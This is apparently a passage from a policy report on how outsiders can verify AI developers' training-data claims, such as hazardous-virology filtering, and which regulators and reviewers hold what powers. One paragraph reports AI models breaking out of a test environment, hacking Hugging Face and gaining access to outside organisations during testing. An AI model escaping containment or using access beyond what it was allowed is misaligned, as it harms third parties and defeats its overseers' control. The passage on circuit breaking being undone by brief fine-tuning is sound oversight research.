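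The best-known marker string has a different purpose, which is to help developers find test files and leave them out of training. The creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put it in their files in 2022. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of test data.

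That conclusion goes too far, because a model that can recite the string may have learned it from blog posts about testing AI. A Google employee has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by the string and searches for the text of the test questions instead. A marker that many people copy can't show which document a model was trained on, so an owner who wants proof should keep her marker secret and use it only once.

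### Capability tests

Markers are no use for our company's virology papers, which were published without any, but a reviewer can still test the model's knowledge. Suppose the company claims in its card that the model has little knowledge of dangerous virology, but the model scores 60% on a test where guessing would score 25%. That claim is then false, but the company's claim about the data may still be true, because the model could have learned the same facts from other sources. A high score is a good reason to demand the data, but it doesn't prove that the company lied about them.

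A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues helps distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. They compared their filtered models with models trained on the unfiltered data and then given extra training, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Both kinds scored low on the biology questions. The researchers then trained both a little further on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working in the other models and the suppressed knowledge came back.

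Repeating this test takes little compute, but a reviewer needs the model's weights, not just access to a chatbot. If the virology score jumps after some harmless training, the model had already learned the material. If the score stays low, the filtering claim becomes more believable but isn't proven, because a developer might find a more durable way to suppress knowledge and the experiment used small models.

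### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A single matching file proves that a document is in a dataset, and if a model reproduces a long passage from the document, it was almost certainly trained on it. To prove that a document was not used, a reviewer needs the complete data, a search that also catches translations and paraphrases, and assurance that the developer used no other data. None of the tests above provides all three.

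Filtering claims are among the hardest statements in a model card to confirm because they assert that something is absent. A reviewer who happens to find a document that should have been removed may easily show that the claim is false, but a search that finds nothing proves little unless it was thorough. "We removed all dangerous virology" is therefore a poor claim, because no realistic amount of checking could establish it.

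Our company's statement is easier to test because it gives numbers. After filtering, 83,800 of the 90,000 virology papers remained, and the company estimates that 540 of those are hazardous, or about one in 155. If outside virologists read 2,000 of the remaining papers at random, they should find about 13 hazardous ones. If they find 40, the company's estimate is much too low. The test would take a few weeks of expert time and require only the virology papers, not all 12 trillion tokens. It can't detect papers that the original term search missed, or a second dataset that the company never mentioned.

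The table lists the least demanding adequate test for each kind of claim. The law determines whether a reviewer can demand the access shown in the last column.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| This document is in the training data | Matching hash, tied to a signed log of the run | The document and the log |
| The data contain no known illegal images | Perceptual fingerprints compared with current lists | The images, and permission to use the lists |
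| About 540 hazardous papers remain | Experts read a random sample of the papers on that subject | The filtered papers |
| We trained the model on this dataset | Memory tests on 1% of the data, with reruns of suspicious stretches | Data, code and checkpoints |
| We trained it on nothing else | None for small additions; for large ones, a signed log with random repeats | The training run while it happens |
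| The developer used my collection | Secret random markers | The model's answers or probabilities, and markers planted before collection |
| The developer used my one post | None, unless the model recites it | The model |
| The model knows little about a dangerous subject | Capability tests before and after harmless further training | The weights, or permission to fine-tune |

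## Finding out who can check, and with what powers

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that academics campaigned for public summaries of training data as "nutrition facts for AI". Anyone can check a food label by buying the food and having a laboratory test it, but a chatbot's customers can't check a summary of its training data because they don't get the data. To test our company's estimate that 540 hazardous papers remain, a reviewer needs access to the papers, enough knowledge of virology to judge them, and no reason to please the company, and hardly any reviewer has all three.

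### What the EU AI Office can demand

On paper, the AI Office comes closest. Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has let the European Commission, of which the Office is part, request the technical documentation a provider must keep and any further information needed to assess the provider's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office, after consulting a board of the member states, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk.

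The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

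Evaluators with access to the weights could give our company's model some harmless further training and see whether its knowledge of dangerous virology returns. But the regulation's list of examples doesn't mention training data. The provider must give access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation, and it could argue that data used to train the model isn't an element of it. The Office should probably request a sample of the papers under Article 91 instead, as information it needs to assess compliance. No court has ruled on either route.

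Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Our company could publish "filtered for quality and safety" at little risk, but it could be fined for a false answer if the Commission formally asked what the filter removed.

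The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

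### What the AI Office has asked so far

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those are not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of those requests did concern training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about model theft, the access they give outside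 evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

No public account of the requests mentions hazardous data or filtering. The requests may still cover them, since Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. A provider that relies on filtering as a safeguard might have had to describe the filtering in its answer.

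The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that these requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine. Even a full answer may not help the publisher of one of the pirated textbooks. The AI Office will check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but not whether it trained on a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. The publisher would have to prove in a national court that the provider trained on its textbook.

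Outsiders can prompt the Office to look at a case. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three channels: a complaint tool for any person or organisation, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with providers. The whistleblower tool is the most promising for hazardous data, because an engineer may know that the company never ran the filter it describes. Members of the public can complain only about what they can see, such as a missing summary. The AI Accountability Lab is sharing its findings on missing summaries with the Office.

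The first formal investigations will probably concern security incidents during testing rather than training data. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office sent both companies requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

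Those investigations would concern security and control, but they raise a legal question that also affects oversight of training data. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers incidents during internal testing. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office would have no right to ask about hazardous data used to train a model that a company uses only in its own research.

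The Office also has few experts. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit and adds that the Office is still building the technical knowledge it needs. The Office can appoint outside experts, but must take account of any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude some of the few people who understand both virology and AI, because the companies want to hire them too.

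### State regulators in America

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. In Europe, a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could face a fine of about $15 million. AB 2013, the state's law on training-data disclosure, sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair business practices. Neither law gives him a routine right to inspect the data. He would have to open an investigation, demand the data, and then find someone who could assess it.

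California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also receives confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A false filtering statement alone is not an incident, so the office might not learn of it until the model had contributed to serious harm. A safety employee who knew about the false statement would have a better way to raise it, because SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general about a serious danger.

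New York's regime begins on 1 January 2027, with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department has experience supervising powerful companies, but judging a virology filter requires different skills.

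Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which could bring auditors much closer to the data. They will check whether large developers have complied with the state's law, including by following their own safety frameworks. If our company's framework promises to filter out dangerous virology, the auditor has a good reason to ask for the filter's error rates and a sample of the papers, but has little reason to look if the framework doesn't mention filtering. A developer can therefore narrow its audit by promising less, so a regulator reading the audit report should also check what the framework leaves out.

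### Government buyers and testers

A buyer can refuse to pay for a model that lacks adequate documentation. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, to obtain basic documents from vendors of large language models, including a model, system or data card. The memorandum implements an order against ideological bias in AI, so it deals mainly with whether a model's answers are truthful and neutral. A purchasing officer could therefore accept a card that covers those points but doesn't mention hazardous data. An agency buying a model for biodefence could still require a filtering statement in its own contract.

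The US government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on developers' cooperation. Unlike most private auditors, government testers can consult weapons specialists with access to classified knowledge. AISI has worked on data filtering itself, through *Deep Ignorance* and the protein-model study, so it is unusually well qualified to judge a filtering statement.

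But neither body can compel a developer to hand over its data or delay a release. Their agreements mainly give them a model to test, not its training data. They depend on developers for access, though not for money, so a developer that dislikes a report can be less helpful next time.

### Data protection authorities

Privacy regulators have the strongest right to see training data. Under the GDPR, a national authority can require a company to provide any information the authority needs, access all the personal data involved, and inspect the company's premises and equipment. It can also ban the processing and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board considers that an authority may order a developer to erase an unlawfully built dataset or the model trained on it.

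These authorities are independent by law, and some, such as Ireland's, have years of experience with AI products. An authority could demand our company's forum posts and check how many names the company's tool had missed.

The same authority would have no reason to open the folder of virology papers, because their hazard is unrelated to privacy. It might still come across hazardous data by accident, such as in a leaked hospital file. Its staff would then need to recognise the danger and know whom to tell. The AI Office and the data protection authorities could agree on a procedure for such cases without a new law.

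### Private auditors

Private reviewers often have better technical skills than regulators. They can also get access that the public never has, as SecureBio did for an unreleased model. OpenAI adopted half of the recommendations from outside reviewers of its gpt-oss tests, but OpenAI decided which ones to adopt.

A private auditor sees only what its contract allows. Our company could hire a virologist to read 2,000 of the remaining papers, or it could limit her to a week of questioning the finished chatbot. It could write "independently tested" on the card in either case. A model card that mentions an outside review should therefore state what the reviewers saw, what they asked for and didn't get, who paid them, and whether they could publish without the company's approval.

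### Platforms, journals and funders

Host platforms can act within hours. Hugging Face can remove a model, restrict access to it or require a better card without a court order. It can see the card and the weights, but usually not the training data. It blocked GPT-4chan only after copies had spread, so checks after publication can come too late. A platform could ask a few questions about hazardous data when someone uploads a biological model, before anyone can download it, but it would still have to find biologists to read the answers. Platforms also have a commercial interest in attracting uploads, and Hugging Face publishes its own models.

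Journals can find experts more easily, because their editors already send biology papers to biologists. They can require a confidential annex and reject papers that lack one. *Science* has accepted tiered access to sensitive data, so the arrangement is practical. But researchers often post a paper and its model online before submitting to a journal, and rejection doesn't take the model down. Conferences have less time per paper, and NeurIPS relies on a program to check dataset descriptions.

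A funder can intervene earliest, before anyone has collected the data or trained the model. It can make a grant conditional on a hazard grade, a provenance record and the right to inspect both. If the researchers break the conditions, the funder can stop paying. But funders want their projects to succeed, and a foundation that has announced a new vaccine model may not welcome a report that the model is too dangerous to release. An outside panel would help, especially if the grant agreement lets it talk to the regulator directly.

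### A model that nobody checks

All of these reviewers can miss a small open biological model. Suppose a start-up with private investors trains a protein model with 650 million parameters on 100 billion amino acids, including many from viruses that infect people. It posts the weights on its own website with a one-page card. By the European Commission's rule of thumb for language models, training took about

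6 × (6.5 × 10⁸) × 10¹¹ = 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/250 of the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, so the AI Office has no role. The state laws on frontier models don't apply either. Even if AB 2013 applies, nobody would have to check the start-up's short public description for hazard. There are no personal data for a privacy regulator to protect.

The start-up has no public funder, has submitted no paper and uses no host platform. AISI or CAISI could download the model and test it, as anyone could, but someone there would first have to hear of it and think it worth the time. Epoch AI's survey found that few developers of biological models document a risk assessment, so the start-up would not be unusual if it had done none.

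It would be better to check models where the data are held than to lower the computing thresholds, which would bring in thousands of harmless models and still miss dangerous fine-tunes that need almost no computation. Bloomfield and colleagues note that governing data before developers can get them is relatively rare in AI safety. If the start-up had to work in a secure research environment, the environment's operator, who could be independent of the start-up, would see the data, the training code and the results.

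Bloomfield and colleagues add that such controls might make it safer to release other models openly, because strangers would have less access to dangerous data for fine-tuning them. But the controls would not stop the start-up from using viral sequences that are already public. For models like the start-up's, a funder, platform or research institute has to volunteer to check them.

### Who should do the auditing

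People who favour state inspection argue that a developer with something to hide won't invite a reviewer, and only a public authority can compel it to accept one. State inspectors also don't rely on the developer for work. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued in its comments on the draft European rules that the Commission's ability to detect the risks the AI Act is meant to address depends on detailed rights of access.

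The power to inspect should stay with a public authority, which can bring in outside specialists for the expertise it lacks. The main objection is that a few dozen officials can't master virology, chemistry and computer security while models change every few months, and that a poor inspection might reassure people more than it should. But an authority doesn't need a large permanent staff to test a claim like our company's, since two virologists spending ten minutes on each paper could read a sample of 2,000 in about four weeks. It needs the right to demand the papers and a list of specialists it can call on. The new European rules let the Commission keep such a list, but it hasn't yet shown that it can fill it with people who are both expert and independent.

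Others want the state to license private auditors and require developers to use them. Audit firms could grow with the industry, pay specialist salaries and visit every large developer each year. But auditors may go easy on the clients who pay them. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on developers, banning them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and withdrawing the licences of auditors who do poor work. Without such measures, a licence mostly certifies that an auditor is competent, and developers can still shop for a lenient one.

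Voluntary review has the advantage of already happening. Developers may show a trusted partner things they would fight in court to keep from a regulator, and both sides can change the tests as they learn. But the developer chooses the reviewer, the questions and often what the public is told, and it can end the arrangement. Supporters reply that voluntary work produces the methods that regulators later require, and research on data filtering may well do so. That is a good reason to continue voluntary review, but it doesn't help with a developer that refuses to take part.

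For hazardous data, the state should have the power to demand a sample, because the hardest claims to check are about material that only the developer can see. Licensed auditors could do routine yearly checks, such as comparing the public card with the full record, and report serious doubts to the state. Voluntary review matters most for small biological models, which would otherwise get no review.

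| Reviewer | Access | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents and further information; weights and source code in an evaluation | Fines, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Right to the training data is untested; few specialists; most biological models are outside its remit |
| California's attorney general | Public reports; more through an investigation | Lawsuits; up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | No routine inspection of data |
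| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Receives reports; the attorney general enforces | A false filtering statement is not an incident |
| New York's new office (from 2027) | Developers' filings and incident reports | The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations | Covers only large frontier developers |
| Illinois auditors (from 2028) | What they need to check compliance with the law | Report their findings | A framework that doesn't mention filtering gives them little reason to check it |
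| US federal buyers | Cards and other vendor documents | Refuse to buy | Main concern is bias, not hazardous data |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Models, by agreement | None over developers | Depend on cooperation; usually don't see the data |
| Data protection authorities | All personal data, premises and equipment | Fines, bans, orders to erase | Hazard without personal data is outside their remit |
| Private auditors | What the contract allows | Advice, and publicity if the contract permits | The developer often chooses and pays them |
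| Host platforms | Cards and weights | Remove or restrict a model | Few biologists; copies survive elsewhere |
| Journals and conferences | The paper, and an annex if they ask | Refuse to publish | The model may already be online |
| Research funders | Whatever the grant agreement gives them | Set conditions, stop payment | No say over privately funded work |
| Operators of secure research environments | Data, training code and results | Refuse access, keep the weights inside | Can't control data that are already public |
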